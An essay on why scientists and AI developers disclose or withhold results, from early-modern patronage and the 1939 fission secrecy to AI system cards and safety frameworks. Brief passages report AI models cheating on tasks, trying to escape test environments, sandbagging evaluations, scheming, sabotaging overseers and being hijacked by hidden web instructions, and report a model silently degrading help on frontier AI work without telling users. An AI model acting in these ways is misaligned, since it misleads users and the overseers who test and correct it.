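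Rivalry between courts strengthened the scholars' position. One patron rarely paid enough, or reliably enough, for a scholar to stop looking for others. A famous astronomer was also worth more to a prince if rival princes had only lesser ones. Economists call it common agency when several employers compete for the same person's services, and in these conditions it tends to give that person better pay and more freedom. David traces this rivalry to feudalism, which had left Europe with many rulers. He contrasts Europe with imperial China, which had the talent but only one government, and did not develop open science.

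The dates fit his account reasonably well. Europeans founded about 2,500 learned societies between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century. Most of the early ones had little to do with science. The Royal Society of London (1660) and the French Academy of Sciences (1666) adopted an existing form of organisation.

But Europe and China differed in many ways besides the number of their courts. Contests also did not always reward openness. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won one by solving cubic equations with a method he kept to himself. He later told it to Gerolamo Cardano, who promised to keep it secret but published it in 1545, which infuriated Tartaglia. Patrons' ignorance explains why experts displayed their achievements to each other, but it doesn't fully explain why they gave away their methods.

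### Why credit might lead to secrecy

Philosophers have approached the question by asking what scientists would do if they cared only about credit. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that such scientists can serve the community better than high-minded ones. Suppose nine equally able scientists can attack a problem by method A, which has a 60% chance of being the right one, or by method B, which has a 30% chance. If each picks the method more likely to be right, all nine choose A and the community has a 60% chance of success. If they instead seek credit, which is shared equally among those who chose the right method, six will work on A and three on B. Each then expects a tenth of the credit, and nobody gains by switching. This split raises the community's chance of success to 90%.

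Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule, which rewards only the first discoverer, makes sense when a second discovery of the same fact is worth little to society. But he later pointed out that the rule rewards sharing only after a discovery. Before then, a scientist who reveals her data and half-formed ideas helps rivals make the discovery first.

Strevens sees the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing preliminary work makes the discovery more likely, so every laboratory can expect more credit if they all share, but each still does better by keeping its own work secret. Strevens concluded that self-interested scientists would willingly sign a social contract that enforced sharing, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people would agree to be governed. On this view, sharing is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it would collapse if scientists stopped expecting it of each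 other.

### Credit for the first step

Strevens's argument is much weaker if scientists can publish a project in instalments. In 1958 the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes worked out the principle of the laser and chose to publish it rather than quietly build one. The paper made them famous, and they obtained a patent that a competitor would otherwise have won a few months later. The paper also started a race to build a laser, which Theodore Maiman won in 1960 with the first working one. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, asked when scientists benefit from publishing at such an intermediate stage.

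Suppose two equally fast laboratories must complete two equally hard steps, each worth 10 units of credit, and one of them has just completed the first. If it publishes, it gets 10 and an even chance at the second step, for an average total of 15. If it keeps the result secret, it has an even chance of completing the second step before its rival completes the first, which would earn it 20. Otherwise the rival catches up and publishes the first step, leaving the first laboratory with only an even chance at the second, worth 5 on average. Secrecy therefore earns an average of 12.5, less than publishing.

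If the second step is instead worth 30, publishing earns 25 and secrecy earns 27.5. The two earn the same when the second step is worth exactly twice the first, which is close to the limit Boyer derives for hard research. He also finds that secrecy is the better choice if the second step is much easier than the first, because whoever completes the first can then complete the second with little extra work.

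Heesen extends the result to any number of scientists, working at different speeds on any number of steps. His main condition is that an early step earns at least as much credit, relative to the time it takes, as any later one. If this holds, sharing each step as soon as it is finished is the only equilibrium, and anyone who holds a step back expects to lose credit. The table gives the expected credit of two scientists in two of his examples, where each step is worth 16.

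| Who shares the first step | Scientist 1 is three times as fast | Second step is three times as quick |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 24 and 8 | 16 and 16 |
| Only scientist 1 | 26.25 and 5.75 | 15 and 17 |
| Only scientist 2 | 23.25 and 8.75 | 17 and 15 |
| Neither | 27 and 5 | 16 and 16 |

When the scientists differ in speed, the slower one always does better by sharing, and if the slower one shares, the faster one does better by sharing too. When the second step is quick, each does better by hiding the first step, whatever the other does. They end up with the same credit as if both had shared, but the result comes later.

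In Heesen's model, scientists keep sharing without a contract or anyone's disapproval. This makes it hard to explain why real scientists do disapprove of secrecy, since a direct competitor gains when someone foolishly withholds a result. Heesen suggests that the disapproval comes from people in neighbouring fields, who want to use the finished work. One test of the two accounts is who complains loudest about secrecy. If Strevens is right, it should be direct competitors, who have kept to the contract by sharing their own results, whereas if Heesen is right, it should be people in neighbouring fields.

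The model assumes that every project eventually succeeds. Strevens allows for failure, which Heesen grants is arguably more realistic. The model also covers only results large enough to publish. Strevens objects that raw data and details of method would stay hidden. Heesen replies that scientists do share much less of this material, and that anyone who wants more of it shared should give credit for it.

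Heesen shows that a norm of sharing can arise even if scientists are not very calculating. If they occasionally switch between sharing and not sharing, and keep the change when it earns them more credit, they end up sharing most of the time. He also checks that the desire for credit came before the norm. In 1610 Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which established his priority without telling rivals what he had seen. The norm of open communication took hold only around 1665, when the first scientific journals appeared. But the anagram is a problem for any theory that explains the norm by priority alone, because it let Galileo claim credit and keep his secret, which journals later made harder to do.

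### When the reward is profit

A company can profit from a product without explaining how it works. In a commercial version of the two-laboratory example, the first step earns no revenue and the finished product earns 20 for whichever company completes it first. A company that publishes the first step has an even chance of finishing the product first, which is worth 10. A company that keeps the step secret has an even chance of finishing the product before its rival completes the first step. If the rival catches up, the company still has an even chance of finishing first, so secrecy is worth 15. Raising the value of the product doesn't help, because publishing the first step still earns nothing. Boyer and Heesen's result for credit therefore doesn't hold for profit unless someone pays for the intermediate step.

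Patents encourage inventors to disclose their work by giving them a temporary monopoly in return. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* models another incentive, in which a company ahead in a research race may disclose its progress to persuade a rival to give up. If competition in the product market is weak, the leader discloses promising results but may hide very good ones. If competition is strong, the leader may rely entirely on secrecy. The more a rival can learn from a disclosure, the more secretive the leader becomes.

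Kitcher's argument carries over better to companies, because a company may also prefer a less promising approach that fewer rivals are pursuing. So does Strevens's point that everyone can gain from an agreement to share, provided that sharing makes success more likely. But an agreement needs enforcement. Heesen relies on neighbours for this, and they can damage a scientist's career far more easily than a company's sales.

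David (2014), in *The Republic of Open Science*, regards commercial research and open science as complementary, so long as society keeps them in balance. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, consider commercial research distinct from academic research and often inferior to it as a source of knowledge. Some companies let their scientists publish, partly because good researchers want credit as well as a salary. Frontier developers can also let their researchers earn credit by publishing, while the company makes its money from the finished model.

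### Paris decides to publish

In early 1939, a few physicists asked their colleagues to give up credit for the sake of safety. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had just reported evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process soon named fission. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

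On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and raised the possibility of withholding results. Joliot-Curie did not reply. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's group there. The Paris group had found them too, and one of its members, Lew Kowarski, took its paper to Le Bourget airport so that it would reach *Nature* in London sooner. The paper appeared on 18 March.

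Fermi disliked secrecy and put the chance of a chain reaction at only about 10%, but he went along with his colleagues, and the Columbia groups asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. At the end of March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Scientists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect the scientists' priority but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. In England, Patrick Blackett expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.

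The Paris group cabled back that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. Szilard tried to reassure them, but Joliot-Curie answered that he had studied the question and favored publishing now. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, and a week later the Paris group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, but it made a chain reaction look likely. Within days two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

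Weisskopf's plan failed even though it addressed the obvious objection, that physicists would lose credit for their results. Withholding a result achieved little unless every capable group did it, and the Paris group had reason to doubt that the others would. The Paris group had also raced to publish first. Joliot-Curie had narrowly missed discovering the neutron in 1932, so he knew that hesitating could lose him a discovery. Europe was still at peace, and the bomb was a conjecture. Szilard had no way to penalize anyone who published, and the journals had made no binding commitments.

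The war led the Paris group to change its mind within months. In October 1939 the group deposited a description of its work on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences in a sealed envelope, which the Academy opened after the war. This let the group establish priority without disclosing the work, as Galileo had done with his anagram.

### The journals go quiet

American physicists kept publishing about fission for another year, although a few withheld papers. In spring 1940 Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite could be used in a reactor. A German measurement in 1941 made graphite look unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing the American figure might have corrected the error, but German officials also had evidence that impurities had caused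 it, so it is hard to say how much the secrecy mattered.

Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93 in the *Physical Review* on 15 June 1940. Element 93 forms after common uranium absorbs a neutron, and it decays into element 94, later named plutonium. Physicists could already guess that 94 might be an explosive much easier to separate than the rare form of uranium. British physicists had stopped publishing such work, but no agreement to do so yet covered McMillan and Abelson. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, pressed for a protest, and the British embassy sent an official to complain to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory.

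The physicist Gregory Breit had already proposed a remedy in April, and by the summer the National Research Council, an American scientific body, had a committee to review papers of possible military interest. Journal editors sent doubtful papers on fission to Breit, who circulated them to a few specialists and told the editors whether to print them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. Scientists whose papers were held back kept their claim to priority. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues submitted a report on element 94 in January 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 under its original date. The delay did not prevent McMillan and Seaborg from sharing a Nobel Prize in 1951.

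Recorded dates had also been part of the failed plan of 1939, so they can't alone explain why the committee succeeded. Its task was much easier than Szilard's because it could work through a handful of American editors, while he had to win over every laboratory in several countries. Germany had overrun France in June 1940, and Kowarski and his colleague Hans von Halban had escaped to England, where they worked in secret. Americans could see the danger of a German bomb. Voluntary restraint also had to last only a year or two. By then, most of the relevant physicists were doing war work under government secrecy rules, and few papers remained to review.

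The silence misled outsiders. On a BBC radio programme in January 1945, Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb demonstrated one a few months later, and Polanyi afterwards told the story to show that nobody can foresee the uses of science. But newspapers had discussed uranium explosives in 1939 and 1940, so the two men's failure may have been due as much to secrecy as to the difficulty of foresight.

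The halt in publication was harder to hide from a specialist. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and they had reported it in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, Flerov went to the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign colleagues had responded. He found no response and no papers on fission from the leading American physicists, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. Buyers reason in a similar way in unraveling, except that they suspect a fault when a seller is silent, whereas Flerov inferred progress.

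Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 urging that Soviet work on uranium resume, and the government ordered it restarted in September. Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British project since autumn 1941, so his letter may have made little difference to the decision.

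## System cards: publishing safety tests with each new model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam. Leo Szilard had asked physicists to hold back results together eighty years earlier, but OpenAI did so by itself. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. GPT-2 was trained on about eight million web pages and could keep a plausible news story going for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper on how the model worked but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size.

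OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a phrase borrowed from software security. It was acting as a norm entrepreneur, since it hoped other laboratories would at least start discussing what to publish. Many researchers were hostile. Anima Anandkumar, a director of research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine *The Gradient* that people had learned to distrust photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and would learn to distrust machine-written text the same way.

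OpenAI released a larger version in May and another in August. Also in August, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its full model on 5 November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The delay gave researchers at Cornell University time to ask people to rate the credibility of machine-written articles. The full model's articles scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so the last step in the release probably added little danger. But the Brown copy undid OpenAI's restraint, as the Paris group's papers had undone Szilard's in 1939. Staged release did not become an industry rule, but another part of the GPT-2 release lasted. OpenAI had put a short document, which it called a model card, next to the code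 to list the model's intended uses and likely failures.

### From model cards to system cards

The idea came from Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, who presented it at a conference a few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2. They wanted every trained model to come with a short account of what it was for, how its makers had tested it and where it performed badly. Above all, they wanted separate results for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor results for one group. One of their examples was a filter for abusive comments. An early version had rated harmless sentences as abusive if they contained words such as "gay".

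A card like this took little work to produce and did not put launch dates at risk. Google published cards for two of its cloud services later in 2019, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, made the card a standard part of each model's page.

Samadi (2026) traces the change from model cards to system cards in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. Meta published a prototype system card in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed. It reasoned that a product may combine many models with ranking rules and policy decisions, so a description of one model leaves out most of what affects the user. Gursoy and Kakadiaris used the same term for scorecards that auditors would fill in when examining a government's automated decisions. OpenAI's first system card, for the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, was closer to Meta's idea than to an audit.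 The company described the risks it had found, such as stereotyped and explicit images, and the filters it had added.

The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 did the most to set the pattern for frontier models. More than fifty outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not. As Samadi notes, OpenAI warned that the card's examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

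OpenAI disclosed much less about how it had built GPT-4, leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. It cited both competition and safety as reasons. The company sold access to GPT-4 without publishing these details, whereas it had described GPT-2 but withheld the model.

### How rivals copied it

Within a year of the GPT-4 card, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all published similar documents with their own models, though nobody had the authority to require it. In July 2023 several companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports, but Anthropic and Meta released their cards for Claude 2 and Llama 2 that same month, so they must have been preparing them before they made the promise.

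Borrowing is easiest to see in the tests developers use. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the system cards of eight developers. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had all tested their models on virology questions associated with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Three of the four had also used laboratory questions from FutureHouse, a research group.

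The companies may also have copied each other's gaps in testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all concentrated on biology, and Anthropic ran no tests for help with chemical weapons on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google also covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Bicchieri's account of imitation would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if the three companies had separately decided that biology was the greater danger.

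Meanwhile, the cards became part of the decision to release a model. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o rated the model's risk in several categories, and the company's policy was not to deploy any model that still rated high after safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than Claude Sonnet 4 and explained the difference in their joint card. By then, a bad test result could in principle hold up a release, which had never been the case with the model cards of 2019.

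### From a test result to a release

A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone may use Fable, which blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

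In biology and chemistry, Anthropic compares the test results with two thresholds from its safety framework. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. It therefore released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

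Getting from the scores to that judgement involves a good deal of discretion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for the next version and quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work unaided, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

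Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most of these cards at length, agreed but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have changed the decision. He rejected Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, because the evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was making this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times.

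A worrying test result usually changes the terms of a release but doesn't stop it. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any models Anthropic had released. The company responded by keeping Fable's filters strict enough to block some harmless requests, though it let all users search source code for security flaws. After a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", but still went ahead with the release.

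Other sections of such a card cover how the model answers harmful requests from ordinary users, whether hidden instructions on a web page can hijack it while it works on its own, and whether it cheats on tasks or tries to escape its test environment. Mowshowitz also lists an assessment of the model's welfare.

### A paragraph in a 319-page card

Outsiders read system cards, as Anthropic found in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, little more than a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. According to Fortune (2026), researchers and developers began protesting within hours about one paragraph in the model's card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the paragraph, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had made the model less effective when asked for help building frontier models, for instance with training infrastructure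 or AI chip design. Users would not be told when this happened.

Anthropic gave way in two days. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, the company had been silently passing such requests to a weaker model, and from 11 June it told users when it did so. Anthropic apologised and told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also issued a corrected version of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, with a list of changes that included this safeguard and the spelling of "behavior".

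Here publication changed a company's conduct without help from a regulator. Rivals may also have learned that disclosure is risky, since Anthropic got into trouble because it had described the restriction. A company that kept quiet about a similar one might have escaped criticism for a long time. Readers can also miss what a company discloses if the card is long. Even *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written by a regular reviewer, acknowledges skipping parts of the card.

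### Three releases without a card

In the spring and summer of 2025, three of the largest American developers each released an important model without a card.

| Model | Released | What the company published afterwards | What it said about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | A card of about six pages on 16 April, with more detail later | The release was experimental |
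| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No card of its own; some results on a web page from 14 May | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | A card dated 20 August | No public reason; an adviser said tests had taken place |

Google's excuse that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental was weak, because it had opened the model to everyone with a free account within a week. It had also not published a card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already on general release. When the card for 2.5 Pro appeared after three weeks, policy researchers called it meagre. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul summit. The missing information mattered because, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Google's later documents, the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

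OpenAI had a better case for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1. The model was less capable than o3, whose card the company published two days later, so outsiders could assume that the more serious dangers had been covered. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, still objected because he regarded system cards as the industry's main way of showing what it had tested. A weaker model can also have its own faults. Owain Evans, an independent researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-4o, to become generally malicious after additional training on insecure code.

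Each company excused itself by saying its model was an exception, which it would have had no reason to do if it saw no obligation to publish a card. Google implied that a full release would need one, and OpenAI implied that a frontier model would, so they were disputing which releases the norm covered.

xAI offered no such explanation. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, replied to critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but for six weeks nobody outside could see the results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and a break with what other large developers did. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working at OpenAI, also attacked the company's handling of safety. Both men worked for direct competitors, which is where Strevens's theory of scientific sharing predicts complaints. The protests against Google and OpenAI fit it less well, since they came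 mainly from journalists, former staff, campaigners and politicians.

None of the three companies paid a fine, and none is known to have lost a large customer. Still, criticism seems to have had some effect on xAI, the one company that had given no excuse. It published cards on or near the day of release for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November. However, its Grok 4 card had only about three pages of results on biology, hacking and deception, while Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 65 pages on deception alone.

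In each of these cases, the company launched its model without a system card, though two of the three companies published one later. By 2026, a California law required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The cards Anthropic published on time that year are therefore weaker evidence of a voluntary norm than its 2023 cards.

### Counting disclosures

The Future of Life Institute checked each developer's documents for tests on four subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that does AI research, and scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own goals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered all four. xAI left out AI research. Meta left out AI research and scheming, and on weapons it said that experts had run tests but did not describe the methods. The institute found no tests on any of the four subjects for the three Chinese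 models in the comparison, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

A larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to a particular model for 31 releases. Only nine of those, or 1.1% of all 857 models, had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the other 13, the company had presumably disclosed something less specific.

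The nine companies released about 95 models each, but many of these were probably small or specialised versions, and American companies don't write a full card for every one of those either. Even so, if Chinese developers expected each other to publish, more than nine releases in nearly six years would have come with results on launch day.

A model may also have been tested even if its developer publishes no results. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute tied to the government, examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that two models were high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But the academy publishes most of its results without naming the models, so they do little to set off unraveling.

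DeepSeek added safety information about R1 when it submitted a paper on the model to *Nature*, which published the paper in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. Referees had asked for more detail, so the older norm of scientific publishing led to disclosure that competition between AI companies had not produced. Disclosure gaps remain for newer models. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it noted that the developer had reported no results on whether attackers could hijack the model while it acted for a user.

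American companies have a poor record on other kinds of disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 items, only some of which concern safety tests. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14, below DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). Meta fell from 60 to 31.

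Part of the drop occurred because the scorers replaced some items and made others harder, but they didn't cause the fall in cooperation. In 2024, 74% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report about themselves, and in 2025 only 30% did. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds companies most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after a model goes on sale.

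Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. That seems right for training data, where scores run from nearly complete to almost nothing, but less convincing for safety tests, where the largest American developers publish similar documents and get into trouble when they don't. This may be because rivals could use information about data and computing power to catch up, but would gain little from a list of dangerous requests that a model refused. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also disclosed far more about how they build their models than those that sell to consumers, which suggests that demanding customers can partly substitute for a norm.

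### Can outsiders check the results?

A system card usually reports what the developer tested and concluded, but often without enough detail for readers to repeat the test or dispute the conclusion. Google left the methods for its deception tests out of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. OpenAI used unpublished questions to test GPT-5's practical knowledge of biology. The developer may also control what readers see of tests done by outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI and its evaluators agree on excerpts from the evaluators' reports, but OpenAI makes the final decision about what goes into its cards.

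The tests that matter most inside a company may not appear in its system cards. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. When those in industry had a real decision to make, they relied on user logs, complaints and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour instead of published benchmarks. One participant saw no clear consequence of a bad score and thought that companies often published benchmarks for public relations. The sample is very small, and the participants worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, so their experience may not apply to tests of weapons knowledge.

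Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding the test questions. Once public, the questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being any safer. Detailed questions about making a pathogen could also help someone trying to make one. Companies can still publish their methods outside the system card, as Google's researchers did in a separate paper on the deception tests.

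But none of this applies to Mowshowitz's complaint. Anthropic could announce in advance, without revealing any test questions, that a feasibility score of, say, 6 out of 10 would count as strong evidence that a model had reached CB-2. If no single number captures the danger and experts must weigh several, a company could still publish the range of results that would make it reconsider. Without that range, readers can't tell whether the company is judging carefully or changing its standard each time a new model does better.

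### Models that never leave the company

Developers publish a system card when a model goes on sale, but by then staff may have been using the model for months to write code and run experiments. During that time, thieves could steal it, and it could sabotage its overseers if it is inclined to. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside testers finished only after broad internal use had begun. If AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic as much as METR estimates, some of the most consequential use of a model is internal.

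Tying disclosure to release also rushes the work. A launch involves many teams and a fixed date, so people rush anything that could delay it, and safety researchers spend time writing documents when they could be improving the tests. A company that finds the reports burdensome might even use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

Reports at regular intervals would avoid some of this. Each quarter, a developer could describe the most capable models it was using, whether or not it planned to sell them, and hold back details for a few months to protect its plans. This relies on evidence from older models to support safety claims about newer ones, which is safe only while progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin. If AI research accelerates sharply, quarterly reports are too infrequent.

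Release dates have the great advantage of being public. Critics could count the days until Google and xAI published their cards because they knew when the models had been released. Outsiders generally don't know when a company first lets its staff use a new model, so they wouldn't protest if a report on it were missing. Full disclosure before any internal use would be as rushed as disclosure before a launch, and companies would resist telling rivals about unannounced products.

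Anthropic has partly separated safety reporting from model releases. It published a system card for Mythos Preview even though it considered models of that class too dangerous for general release at the time, and in August 2026 it issued a risk report that was not part of any model's card.

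## Safety frameworks: publishing limits in advance

A developer publishes its safety framework before testing a model and the system card afterward. A company that writes down its limits before it knows which product they will delay will find it harder to justify exceptions later. The idea came from a small group of evaluators who had no power over any developer.

### An evaluator's proposal

In 2023, METR proposed that every developer publish a responsible scaling policy. METR was then the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4. Each policy would state which abilities the company could handle safely with its existing protections, and which signs would mean it was too dangerous to continue until those protections improved. METR hoped to win over people who wanted to halt AI development immediately. People sceptical of the danger could sign too, because they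 would be agreeing to stop at a point they never expected to reach.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. METR explained the general idea on its website a week later, so other companies saw the proposal together with a working example. METR fits the description of a norm entrepreneur better than any developer does, because it had no model to sell.

OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which credited responsible scaling policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt something similar, though OpenAI used its own name for the policy and its own four-level scale of risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Developers continued to borrow from one another. The second version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), notes in its footnotes that the company's new reports on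 capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks.

Days after Google DeepMind's publication, sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish frameworks of their own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025, but ten months later METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed only twelve. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, which had both signed in Seoul, were not on the list, and neither was penalized.

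Companies gave up little by signing at first because no model was near the limits. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, it had been confident its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of the models' own limitations. Compliance during those years is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when a limit restricts what it wants to do.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

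OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, tracks an ability only if the company can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

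Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can do all the engineering itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

Testers then have to draw out everything the model can do, because a determined user will. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects this, it looks for a better way to bring out the model's ability or assumes a cautious upper limit for it.

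The result determines the safeguards. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI requires security against theft and, before outsiders may use the model, protection against misuse. A model at Critical needs safeguards even during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

Somebody then has to decide whether the model has exceeded the limit and whether the safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. They need approval from the board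 and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. So at both companies, the people who apply the limit are also responsible for the company's revenue.

### Where the frameworks agree

METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
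| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company promised oversight and updates, which rarely delay anything. A third of them set no conditions for halting development, though the Seoul pledge included such a halt. The six policies with all nine elements belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. xAI's policy set thresholds, but METR found no conditions for halting development, no schedule for tests and no commitment to eliciting models' full capabilities during testing.

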